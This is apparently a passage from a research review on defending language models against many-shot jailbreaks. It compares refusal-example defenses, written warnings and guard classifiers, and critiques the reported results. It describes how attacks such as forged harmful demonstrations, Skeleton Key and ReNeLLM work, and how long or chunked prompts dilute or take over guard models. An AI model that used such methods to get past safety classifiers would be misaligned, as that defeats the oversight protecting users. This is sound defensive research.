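The identity also holds for any context, even one without demonstrations, and for a network with random weights, so it can't show by itself that the change in weights resembles training on the demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on a suitably chosen loss, so the important question is whether that loss is related to the task. They found that the loss was related to the task in transformers trained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context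 Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to more kinds of block and leaves models trained on language to future work. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) studied one such model, LLaMa-7B, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They found that reordering eight demonstrations affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently, and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

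Chen and colleagues take the equivalence as their starting point. They define the representation of the target request x after N harmful demonstrations as the one that a gradient step on those demonstrations would produce, and keep only the part of the change proportional to the step size η:

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇L_i

Z(x) is the internal representation of the request, L_i is the training loss on the i-th harmful answer, and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the weights. The paper presents the formula as a proof that demonstrations move the representation in the direction of fine-tuning. But the formula assumes that reading demonstrations amounts to a gradient step, which is the point in dispute. The paper doesn't test this directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and comparing how fine-tuning and the demonstrations each shift the representation.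 It does acknowledge in its limitations section that the theory is an approximation.

The formula also fits the paper's own results badly. It divides by N, so it averages over the demonstrations. Unless η grows with N, which the paper gives no reason to expect, 256 similar demonstrations should move the request about as far as one does, but the drift plot shows otherwise.

Position is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the target request as the sum of the harmful shift and a safe shift from the refusal example. Order doesn't change a sum, so this predicts that the refusal example should work equally well at the start, middle or end. Real training steps do depend on order, but only through the terms that the approximation drops.

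Taken literally, the safe shift should even be zero, because Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, and each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the target request can't alter the request's representation, only what comes later, including the point from which the model begins its answer. SafeEnd may well work, but not by restoring the request's original representation.

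### Can one refusal outweigh hundreds of harmful demonstrations?

Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal produces an unusually large and concentrated gradient because safety training taught the model to give much the same answer to many different harmful requests. They didn't measure these gradients. Their evidence comes from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), in which Zhang, He and colleagues repaired models fine-tuned to be harmful.

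SafeEnd's example also comes from that study. Zhang, He and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, paired them with refusals, and used an optimization procedure to select the pair that best restored safe behavior when they trained on it. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples had raised its ASR to 95.2%. Training it on a single general refusal, such as the one about security checks, then lowered the ASR to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals about one category of harm were less effective, with ASRs ranging from 0.6% for illegal activity to 16.4% for malware.

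This shows that one refusal can be a very effective training example. But the repair changed the weights over ten passes through the example, while SafeEnd only has the model read it once. Reading the refusal probably has a much weaker effect, since placing it at the start of the prompt lowered the HarmBench ASR by just 5.5 points. Chen and colleagues didn't try any other refusal, so it is unknown whether the optimized choice matters in a prompt.

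### What is the model answering?

The last request in an ordinary prompt is the one the model is supposed to answer, but with SafeEnd it is the defender's question about security checks, and the prompt already contains a reply to it. The paper gives the wording of the example and the order of the parts, but not the full template with its role markers.

The example might form two complete turns after the target request, so that the conversation ends with the assistant's refusal and the model must write another assistant message with nothing new to respond to. Or it might be plain text inside the user's message, after the target request. The paper's table of running times fits this second reading slightly better, since it describes SafeEnd as appending the sample "to the query". In either case, the model could repeat the refusal, comment on the example or ask what the user wants. LlamaGuard-3,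 the classifier that judged the answers, would presumably pass all of these as safe, so the ASR would fall whether or not the model had recognized the attack.

SafeEnd's results on conversational attacks make it plausible that the model keeps responding to the defender's example. Against Crescendo and X-Teaming, its ASR is 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, including Crescendo on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests without the defense. Neither attack depends on a block of harmful demonstrations, so a theory about such demonstrations gives little reason to expect better results here than against the many-shot attack. But both attacks depend on drawing the model into a conversation, which would fail if the model kept responding to the defender's example.

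However, Chen and colleagues report almost no loss on ordinary benchmarks. If they used the same template there, the model can evidently return to an earlier request when it is a school mathematics problem, so it is not totally confused. The model might still return to harmless requests and drop harmful ones, which is what a defender wants, or the trailing refusal might just make it easier for the model to avoid the harder cases.

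One test that would help separate these explanations is to put a harmless question and answer after the target request, to see whether the refusal itself matters or only the interruption. Researchers would need to run this test on each model, because harmless examples can affect models differently. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* reports that, across four models, mixing helpful answers to harmless requests in among harmful demonstrations lowered harmful compliance in some models and raised it in others.

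The other test would put the refusal after the attacker's demonstrations but before the target request. This would keep the refusal close to the answer and still leave the attacker's request last. Zhang and colleagues chose this position for their gated defense, which leaves low-risk prompts unchanged and can refuse the riskiest ones outright. The SafeEnd position test goes from the middle of the attack straight to after the target request, so it can't separate the effect of being close to the answer from the effect of coming last.

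Closeness probably matters to some extent, since the middle position beat the start by 16 to 18 points in every column. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) raises the same possibility for written instructions. Its system prompts did surprisingly well against short jailbreak prompts, and the researchers suspected this was because the instructions sat so near the attack. To test this, they inserted varying amounts of text from public-domain books between the two.

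### How far to trust the comparison

The 32-shot label on the SafeEnd paper's main table is doubtful, because the undefended HarmBench figures for Llama and Qwen match the peaks that a later test gives for 64 and 256 shots. The table may therefore report each model's worst result instead. SafeEnd's rates hardly vary with the number of shots, so correcting the figures would probably not change the ranking of defenses. However, Qwen's undefended rate at 32 shots would be 22.0%, which would roughly halve SafeEnd's improvement on that model.

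The ICD baseline used ten refusal examples, but the paper doesn't specify where they were placed. ICD usually puts them at the start, and the result is consistent with that. The ten examples gave 55.0% on HarmBench, close to the 58.0% for SafeEnd's single example at the start. A fair comparison would have put ICD's ten examples at the end as well. As it stands, the table's apparent comparison of methods is mostly a comparison of positions.

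ICD's results are also oddly regular. On Llama, it prevented between 12.5% and 14.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in all eight combinations of attack and benchmark, even though the attacks work in different ways. In the original tests by Wei and colleagues, one refusal example prevented anywhere from 5% to all of such attacks, depending on the attack and the model. Another baseline, Goal Prioritization, is hard to identify because the paper describes it as generating and ranking five candidate responses but cites a work on training models to prioritize some instructions over others.

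An appendix lists the average prompt length for eight models with SafeEnd applied. All eight numbers match those in *X-Teaming* (2025), which reports them as the average length of its own successful attacks. Six of the eight models don't appear in SafeEnd's other tests. This isn't direct evidence against the attack success rates, but together with the mislabeled shot counts it is a good reason to wait for an independent replication before relying on those rates.

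### Choosing refusals to match the attack

ICD and SafeEnd use the same refusal examples for every prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), which looks up refusal examples that resemble the incoming prompt.

Chen, Wei and colleagues first showed a weakness of ICD's fixed examples. Against Skeleton Key, an attack that persuades the model to relax its rules, ICD lowered the average success rate on three models only from 53% to 41%. They then gave ICD examples of refusing requests disguised by another attack, ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing a table. These examples worked no better against Skeleton Key, which succeeded 42.5% of the time. Examples of refusing one kind of disguise evidently don't help the model much with another.

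SCR works as follows:

1. The defender builds a store of refusal examples. In the tests it held 50,000 harmful requests from a public dataset, each with a refusal.
2. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender applies it to a batch of harmful requests, has a well-protected model write the refusals, and adds these pairs to the store. The tests used 100 per attack.
3. For each incoming prompt, an embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the software finds the stored requests with the most similar numbers.
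4. The software places the best matches, typically four, before the user's request.

Ordinary users go through the same steps, so they receive refusal examples too.

With only 8 to 16 examples of a new attack in the store, the lookup almost always retrieved examples of the right attack for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, even among 50,000 other examples. It was less accurate for an attack that translates requests into Marathi, partly because the store already held other multilingual prompts.

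The table shows the average ASR in percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Self-Reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second model to refine the request.

| Attack | No defense | Self-Reminder | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful demonstrations | 45.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Transferred suffix | 34.9 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
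| PAIR | 33.3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| TAP | 29.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Translation | 13.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

SCR has the lowest average in every row, but its effect varies widely between models. With 50 harmful demonstrations, SCR reduced the ASR from 34.5% to 0.5% on Llama, but only from 32.8% to 14.0% on Qwen. Against Skeleton Key, SCR lowered Qwen's ASR from 42.9% to 32.6%, while ICD raised it to 48.0%.

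ICD did much better here than in the SafeEnd paper. On the same Llama model, it lowered the success rate of a 50-shot attack from 34.5% to 14.5%, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a drop from 63.5% to 55.0% at a nominal 32 shots. The demonstrations and judges differed, so both results could be correct, but ICD's weakness in the SafeEnd comparison may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues set it up.

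Some of SCR's advantage may not come from retrieval, because its template also includes written instructions. An instruction to be safe and ethical comes before the refusals, and an instruction to answer the coming query in the same spirit comes after them. SCR thus combines refusal examples with something like Self-Reminder, which on its own did about as well as ICD against the 50-shot attack. Isolating the effect of how the refusals are chosen would require testing fixed or random refusals in the same template, and Chen, Wei and colleagues report no such test.

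The position of SCR's refusals in the 50-shot test is unclear as well. If the software treats the whole attack as the user's query, the refusals go at the start, which makes SCR's success hard to reconcile with SafeEnd's position test. If it treats only the last message as the query, the refusals go right beside the target request, and their position may partly explain SCR's success. The lookup also depends on what counts as the query, because a numerical summary of the whole attack may reflect the 50 harmful demonstrations far more than the target request.

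The results for Translation, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM apply to a defender who has already seen the attack and stored 100 examples of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SCR may struggle with attacks unlike anything in its store. An attacker might also reword a known attack until the lookup misses it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a detection system that looks up known attack prompts, provides some evidence of this. When its developers swapped in synonyms to make attacks less similar to the stored prompts, the lookup missed more of them, although the system's other checks kept overall detection strong.

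SCR's preference for matching examples does not necessarily conflict with the finding of Zhang, He and colleagues that general refusals worked better than specific ones. They were choosing among topics of harm, for use in training. Against ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, SCR mainly matches the form of the attack, so the model sees an assistant refuse a request disguised in the same way as the one it is about to receive. A refusal of a plain question about security checks would not show the model that disguise.

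### Why counting refusals is not enough

Adding more refusals made little difference in either line of work. In the SafeEnd paper, ICD's ten examples did only three points better than one example at the start. With SCR, going from two retrieved examples to four lowered the average ASR over Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM from 18.5% to 16.2%. These tests used about 100 prompts per attack, so a gap of two points could easily be noise. ICD's average on the same attacks was 30.6%, 12 points worse than SCR with two retrieved examples.

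The log-odds model gives every refusal the same value, so it predicts that about 196 are needed against 205 harmful demonstrations. A refusal's position and the choice of example can change that value a great deal. SafeEnd's example was worth 3.7 units at the end of the prompt. Even at that value, the log-odds model would require 27 copies, but Chen and colleagues report that one was enough against 256 demonstrations. A refusal in last place therefore seems to do more than add a larger value to the log-odds. It may change which part of the prompt the language model responds to, in which case the number of harmful demonstrations before it would matter much less.

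## How well do written warnings work?

The Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD) of Anil and colleagues, a written warning of about 75 words, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. In the same test, 20 refusal examples lowered it to 54%. The CWD result comes from one experiment on a model from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a replication on a newer one. Similar defenses have had much more mixed results.

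### What the warning tells the model

CWD puts a paragraph before the user's message and a one-line reminder after it. The paragraph says that the coming question may be a trick to make the model act against its values, and that the model should think before answering and may refuse. It also says that the question may be harmless, so the model should judge the intent carefully. The reminder, in parentheses, is to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles".

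Neither text mentions demonstrations or suggests that the earlier dialogue might be forged. CWD is a general warning about tricky questions, though it also happened to work against many-shot attacks. The reminder had no special authority, because Anil and colleagues added it to the end of the user's prompt, where an attacker can also write. An operator could now put it in a system message after the user's turn, which might make it stronger, but the published test didn't cover this.

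### One test on one model

The attacks used 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues report that CWD kept the ASR low at every length, but they give an exact figure only for 205. The drop is far too large to be chance. If the 2% covers all 256 test questions, about five of them got a harmful answer, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 4.5%. If it covers only the deception category, perhaps 64 questions, that is one harmful answer, and the interval reaches about 8%. The classifier that judged the answers was about 98% accurate on hand-labeled examples, so its mistakes could account for the entire 2% or could hide a few more successful attacks. The warning lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 4.3, compared with 0.3 for the 20 refusals.

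Anil and colleagues attacked five models but tested the defenses only on Claude 2.0. Some of the team also repeated the attack with HarmBench requests, but didn't try the defenses there. The team always used the opening paragraph and the reminder together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

They also didn't try the warning on harmless prompts. This is the most serious gap, because the judge only separated refusals from potentially harmful answers. A warning that made the model refuse everything would have scored even better than CWD. The sentence about harmless questions looks like an attempt to prevent this, but they report no figures on whether it worked. Anil and colleagues say that future work should measure how much CWD reduces the model's usefulness.

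"Many-shot Jailbreaking" does not fit a power law to the defended model, so it does not show whether CWD lowers the exponent or raises the floor of the curve. By the paper's own criterion, a real solution has to do one or the other. The paper reports only success rates for CWD, and these can stay near zero while the underlying probability of a harmful answer keeps rising. A low success rate up to 205 shots is therefore weak evidence that the defense would hold at 2,000.

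Outsiders can't repeat the exact experiment because the code, model and data are proprietary. But the full text of the warning is public, so it would be easy to test on other models with a public set of harmful requests.

### Did a classifier help?

News coverage often credits the 2% to a different method. The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* and Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* both attribute it to a technique that classifies and modifies the prompt before the model receives it. The wording comes from Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work by Anil and colleagues, which presents the result as an example of "classification and modification of the prompt".

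The experiment added the warning to every prompt and used a classifier only to judge the answers. The summary may describe how Anthropic meant to use such a warning in its products. It compares the approach with the company's handling of election questions, where the software identifies relevant queries and adds context to them.

The difference matters because a classifier misses some attacks. Suppose it catches a share d of them, only those prompts get the warning, and the rest succeed as often as before. The ASR is then

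2%·d + 61%·(1 − d)

which is 7.9% if the classifier catches 90% of attacks and 2.6% if it catches 99%. In exchange, most harmless prompts would escape the warning, so gating could reduce whatever CWD costs ordinary users. But the 2% figure belongs to the version without gating, in which every user's prompt carries the warning.

### Earlier written defenses

CWD is closely related to Self-Reminder, a 2023 defense that tells the model both before and after the user's query not to produce harmful content. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, using 50 jailbreak prompts, each combined with 20 harmful questions. Self-Reminder lowered ChatGPT's average ASR from 66.4% to 28.1%.

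Goal prioritization is meant to fix a perceived basic weakness in reminders of this kind, which stress safety but don't tell the model whether safety outranks helpfulness when the two conflict. It tells the model that safety comes first and shows it two examples, a harmless request with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. It also has the model write short "internal thoughts" about whether the request conflicts with that priority before responding. This lowered ChatGPT's attack success rate to 3.6%, or 7.8% against an attack adapted to the defense. Because the method combines an instruction, examples and written reasoning, the 3.6% can't be credited to the instruction alone. CWD also partly addresses the conflict, since its reminder makes answering conditional on the model's principles.

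Self-Reminder's effect varied greatly between models. On GPT-4 it lowered the average ASR from 48.3% to 7.2%, a reduction of 85%. On Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model, it lowered the ASR only from 68.2% to 56.3%, a reduction of 17%. It also worsened performance on ordinary questions by different amounts. ChatGPT's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 97% to 95%, while Llama-2-13B-Chat's fell from 91% to 74%. CWD therefore may not work as well on other models as it did on Claude 2.0, and it may noticeably worsen their answers to ordinary questions.

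None of the 50 jailbreak prompts was a many-shot attack. The closest test to a replication of CWD on newer models is the Self-Reminder baseline in Chen, Wei and colleagues' study of Safety Context Retrieval. Against 50 harmful demonstrations, it about halved the average attack success rate, to 21.3%, much as ICD did. That reduction is useful but far smaller than CWD's. The wording of the warning, the model or the judge could explain the difference, and the existing tests can't show which.

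More recent comparisons haven't filled that gap. When Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd in 2026, they left CWD out. Their Goal Prioritization baseline lowered the many-shot ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 63.5% to 52.0%. But their description of it doesn't match the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, so this poor result is probably weak evidence about how well written instructions work.

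### Adding examples to a written safety prompt

Refusal examples and written instructions are both easy to add to a prompt, so a defender might want to use them together. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination with two kinds of system prompt. A role-style prompt describes what the model is (a safe, helpful and harmless assistant), while a task-style prompt describes its job (to give helpful and safe responses). Each prompt was combined with either three ordinary questions with answers or three harmful requests with refusals.

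The attacks combined the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench with six jailbreak templates. The table gives the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged safe. Qwen3-8B-Think is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, so it writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | No defense | Role-style | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task-style | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
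| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Both prompts helped every model when used alone, but adding examples was riskier. With the task-style prompt, three ordinary examples lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's safety by 21.2 points, to below its level with no defense. Adding either refusals or ordinary questions as examples made the reasoning model less safe under both prompts, and refusals lowered its safety more.

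Wang and colleagues say that examples strengthen role-style prompts and weaken task-style ones, but only the weakening is well supported. They report an average gain of 2.0 points from adding ordinary examples to the role-style prompt, but the four non-reasoning models in their table average 1.4. With the reasoning model included, the average gain is 0.1. Their reported average loss of 6.6 points for the task-style prompt includes the reasoning model, so the two reported averages aren't comparable.

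Across all four benchmarks, average safety fell for every combination of prompt style and example type. With the role-style prompt, it fell by 0.6 points with ordinary examples and 0.9 with refusals. With the task-style prompt, it fell by 3.0 and 4.0 points, respectively. The reasoning model accounts for the 0.6-point drop, since the other four models gained about 0.8 points on average. Results also varied widely between models and benchmarks, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 7.6 points, each larger than the size of the corresponding average change. Even with the task-style prompt, ordinary examples raised safety by 4.7 points on Qwen3-8B.

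Wang and colleagues suggest that examples of good behavior reinforce the identity in a role-style prompt but draw attention away from the instruction in a task-style one. They say the instruction's share of the model's attention shrinks roughly in proportion to L₀/(L₀ + L_F), where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F is the length of the examples. But a role-style prompt is also a short text at the start, so the same dilution should weaken it. The two prompts aren't very different in content either, because the role-style one also tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The formula also implies that longer examples should do more damage, yet on Llama-2 and Qwen-7B the ordinary examples damaged the task-style prompt more than the refusals did, even though Wang and colleagues say the refusals were longer. They acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses and that they haven't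 examined attention inside the models to check them.

CWD's result is also hard to explain by length alone. Its two warnings made up well under 1% of a 205-shot prompt, yet the attack almost always failed.

This study is only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks because none of its six templates contains harmful demonstrations. The templates assign the model an unrestrained persona, press it to begin with agreement, discourage refusals or disguise the request as poetry. Still, the results are a good reason to test a warning and refusal examples together before deploying both, especially on a reasoning model.

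### Why might a warning beat refusal examples?

Anil and colleagues don't explain the gap between CWD and ICD. Part of it may come from how close each defense's text was to the answer. ICD's 20 refusals came before the attack, with up to 205 harmful demonstrations between them and the answer, whereas CWD's reminder came right before the answer. SafeEnd's single refusal also worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start, so CWD's advantage over ICD may depend as much on the text's position as on its content. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Self-Reminder also puts an instruction after the user's query, and it did no better than ICD against 50 demonstrations.

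An instruction may work differently from an example. In the two-mode account, an example refusal is evidence about how the assistant behaves, and an attacker can outweigh it with more harmful examples. An instruction tells the model what to do regardless of what the examples show.

Under the two-mode formula, if every harmful demonstration adds 0.5 units of log-odds, 205 of them bring the log-odds of the harmful mode to about 98. Lowering the attack's success rate to 2% would then require subtracting about 102 units, as much as 204 refusals would. One paragraph and a reminder seem unlikely to supply that much evidence. They might instead reduce the weight of each harmful demonstration, in which case making the attack longer would help the attacker little. However, if the evidence grows only logarithmically, as the power law suggests, a fixed reduction of 4.3 units is enough to explain the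 result, and an attacker could offset it by doubling the length of the attack several times. The published success rates are consistent with both explanations.

Some evidence on other attacks favors the instruction explanation. Self-Reminder helped GPT-4 much more than Vicuna, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models are easier to defend this way because they follow instructions better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the role-style prompt raised the reasoning model's safety by 38.8 points, the largest gain for any model, but adding example refusals then lowered it by 13.2 points. This shows that instructions and examples act differently, at least for that model.

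CWD also asks the model to reflect, and this might matter more than the warning. Goal prioritization, which makes the model write its reflections down, did far better on ChatGPT than Self-Reminder, which doesn't. But goal prioritization also added examples and an explicit priority, so the written reflections may not explain the difference. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since Qwen3-8B was less safe with its reasoning mode on than off in every column of the table. Asking the model to consider the user's intent may still help, because it directs the reasoning toward the right question. Claude 2.0 had no separate reasoning mode, so any reflection in the CWD test had to happen in the answer or in the model's internal processing.

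Another possible explanation is that CWD's reminder works by interrupting a pattern. In a many-shot prompt, an answer immediately follows every earlier request, but the reminder separates the final request from its answer. Perhaps any sentence in that position would weaken the attack.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations by testing three defenses against the same attacks: the opening paragraph alone, the reminder alone, and ICD's 20 refusals moved to just before the target request. If the reminder gets close to 2% and the opening paragraph does little, nearness to the request matters a great deal. If the moved refusals work as well as the reminder, an instruction has no special advantage. Replacing the reminder with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a request to answer in English, would show whether the interruption alone is enough. Removing only the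 request to reflect would show what it contributes.

The experiment should also record the probability of a harmful answer at each attack length, as Anil and colleagues did for undefended models, to show whether the warning lowers the exponent or only raises the intercept. It should include harmless prompts in every condition to measure over-refusal.

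## Can a classifier recognize a many-shot attack before the model reads it?

Good classifiers recognize most many-shot prompts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested six open guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on 320 many-shot prompts. Two guards flagged more than 99% of the prompts, three flagged 75 to 81%, and one flagged only 11%. When the guards also scored each prompt in short pieces, all six flagged every prompt. However, every prompt was an attack, so the test can't show how often the guards would flag prompts from honest users. A guard that flagged any long series of questions and answers would also have scored 100%.

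### What a classifier receives and returns

An input classifier scores all or part of a prompt, and the software blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more prompts from honest users.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the instructions for an input classifier that Anthropic trained to detect requests about chemical weapons. The classifier receives the whole dialogue, including any system prompt. It completes a sentence stating whether the dialogue was harmful, based on whether any turn, from either speaker, requests or provides dangerous information. Under these rules, a single dangerous answer in a forged assistant turn justifies blocking the dialogue, whatever the target request is.

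The most obvious sign of a many-shot attack is the harmful content of the demonstrations, which gives a classifier hundreds of chances to detect the attack. But this only helps if the demonstrations involve the kind of harm the classifier is meant to detect. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations on other topics can also elicit deception, so an attacker might fill the prompt with other kinds of harm and leave a chemical-weapons classifier only the target request to detect.

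Software can easily detect the repeated dialogue pattern by counting speaker labels. But a harmless prompt with 200 worked examples has the same pattern, and so does a saved conversation. The pattern is therefore more useful for flagging prompts for closer inspection than for blocking them.

The target request alone is a strong signal of an attack. It is usually a plain harmful question that the model would refuse without the demonstrations, and guard models train mostly on short texts of this kind.

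Finally, the host can look inside the main model. A linear probe takes the model's internal activations at each token, a long list of numbers a, and computes

P(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe is very cheap. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

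Many-shot attacks might interfere with this signal. The drift plot by Chen and colleagues suggests that harmful demonstrations make a harmful request look harmless internally, so a probe trained only on isolated requests could also misclassify it as harmless. A probe that also scores the demonstrations or the answer has more chances to detect the attack.

### Why perplexity filters miss fluent demonstrations

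A perplexity filter looks for improbable text. If a prompt has T tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/T)·Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the language model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. High perplexity can expose an optimized suffix, which often looks like random characters. But harmful demonstrations are written in ordinary sentences, so perplexity doesn't distinguish them from harmless text.

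A longer attack may be more likely to pass a perplexity filter. If the filter uses a model that learns from the demonstrations in the prompt, each new demonstration should have lower perplexity than the last.

The filter did poorly in Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the many-shot ASR from 63.5% to 56.5% on HarmBench requests and from 74.8% to 67.0% on AdvBench. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ASR fell from 39.5% to 35.5% on HarmBench and from 43.5% to 39.0% on AdvBench. ICD was also weak but did slightly better in all four cases. The filter added about 0.9 seconds to a 64-shot prompt. Chen and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models because it needs token probabilities, although a defender could compute those with a separate model.

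The exact figures warrant some caution. In all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, the filter removed between 10% and 12.5% of the successful attacks, even though the four attacks produce quite different text. This regularity is hard to explain because the paper doesn't give the filter's threshold or the share of harmless prompts it blocked.

A content classifier would have been a more informative baseline. To keep their data consistent, Chen and colleagues checked that LlamaGuard-3 labeled both the question and the answer unsafe in every harmful demonstration. Scoring the demonstrations one at a time with the same guard would therefore have caught every standard many-shot attack in their test.

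### Scoring the whole prompt, its pieces or its last turn

The simplest way to use a guard is to give it the whole prompt, but most guards get worse as the text gets longer. Chen, Wu and Hu hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall, the share of harmful texts flagged, fell from 73% to 23% across 15 guards and settings. Accuracy on harmless texts fell by only 1.3 points, so length mainly made the guards miss more harmful text.

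Most of the loss came from dilution. Recall fell from 76% to 25% when Chen, Wu and Hu filled the extra space with harmless text, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled it with copies of the harmful text. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input. In six guards, attention to the harmful text at the point of decision was three to five times lower in the longest prompts than in the shortest.

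A standard many-shot attack is closer to the test with repeated copies, because most of the prompt is harmful. Dilution should therefore matter less, and five of the six guards did reasonably well. The table gives recall in percent.

| Guard | Harmful text, 250 words | Same task, 32,000 words | Many-shot, whole prompt | Many-shot, with pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 14.5 | 75.0 | 100 |
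| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 25.1 | 75.6 | 100 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1 | 16.9 | 80.6 | 100 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 50.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 87.9 | 33.5 | 100 | 100 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 32.4 | 10.6 | 100 |

The six guards' average detection score fell from 93.3 to 39.4 as the many-shot prompts became 16 times longer. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard missed only one prompt between them, so the other four must have averaged about 9 on the longest attacks.

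YuFeng-XGuard failed to return a valid verdict in 88% of cases because the demonstrations had taken over its output. A guard built from a language model also learns from examples in its context, so a many-shot attack on the main model can work on the guard too.

Chen, Wu and Hu counted each invalid verdict as a miss. An operator could instead block any prompt that gets an invalid verdict, which would have raised this guard's recall to almost 99%. Invalid verdicts alone would have blocked only 0.2% of the long Wikipedia prompts. But harmless prompts with hundreds of examples might also produce invalid verdicts, and the test included no such prompts.

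Scoring the prompt in pieces addresses both dilution and length. Chunked Detection divides the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the guard score each one separately, and flags the prompt if any piece looks unsafe. The tested version scores the whole prompt first and scores the pieces only if the guard finds nothing. At about 125 tokens per demonstration, a 512-word piece holds around five complete demonstrations, which is enough for the guard to judge but probably too few to control its output.

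Scoring a prompt in pieces takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. A prompt of about 32,000 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 6% of harmless prompts of that length. With 64-word pieces and the same error rate, it will flag 40%. On the hidden-text test, piecewise scoring still improved a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms from 64.9 to 82.0. False alarms were somewhat easy to avoid on that test, because Chen, Wu and Hu had removed any Wikipedia passage that a set of guards had flagged as unsafe. Piecewise scoring also did better when the filler was real conversations or source code, though harmful texts were far more common in these tests than in real traffic.

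A guard that scores segments of a prompt separately may also miss harm that depends on their combination. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that spread a harmful request over segments that look harmless individually.

Giving the guard only the last turn avoids most of these problems, because the input is short and contains no demonstrations to dilute it. In a related experiment, Chen, Wu and Hu removed all the filler from around the harmful text, which raised average recall from 48% to 70%. Even with the filler gone, the guards still missed about 30% of harmful texts on average.

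The approach has two further gaps. A final request such as "now do the same for the next one" can't be understood without the earlier turns. Also, a chat user who pastes a forged transcript puts the whole attack into a single turn, so the software would first have to find where the target request begins.

Scoring the last turn in context, where the guard reads the whole prompt but judges only the final request, would resolve the first problem. But because the guard would again read a long prompt, the demonstrations might dilute the evidence or take over the guard. Chen, Wu and Hu didn't test this version. A defender could reasonably combine a check of the last turn with piecewise scoring of the rest, since the two methods have different weaknesses.

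### When the long prompt contains nothing harmful

A detector that looks only for harmful examples could miss attacks that don't use them. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long prompts of harmless or even meaningless text can also weaken refusals. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, with 50 harmful requests that models had refused when asked directly. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did.

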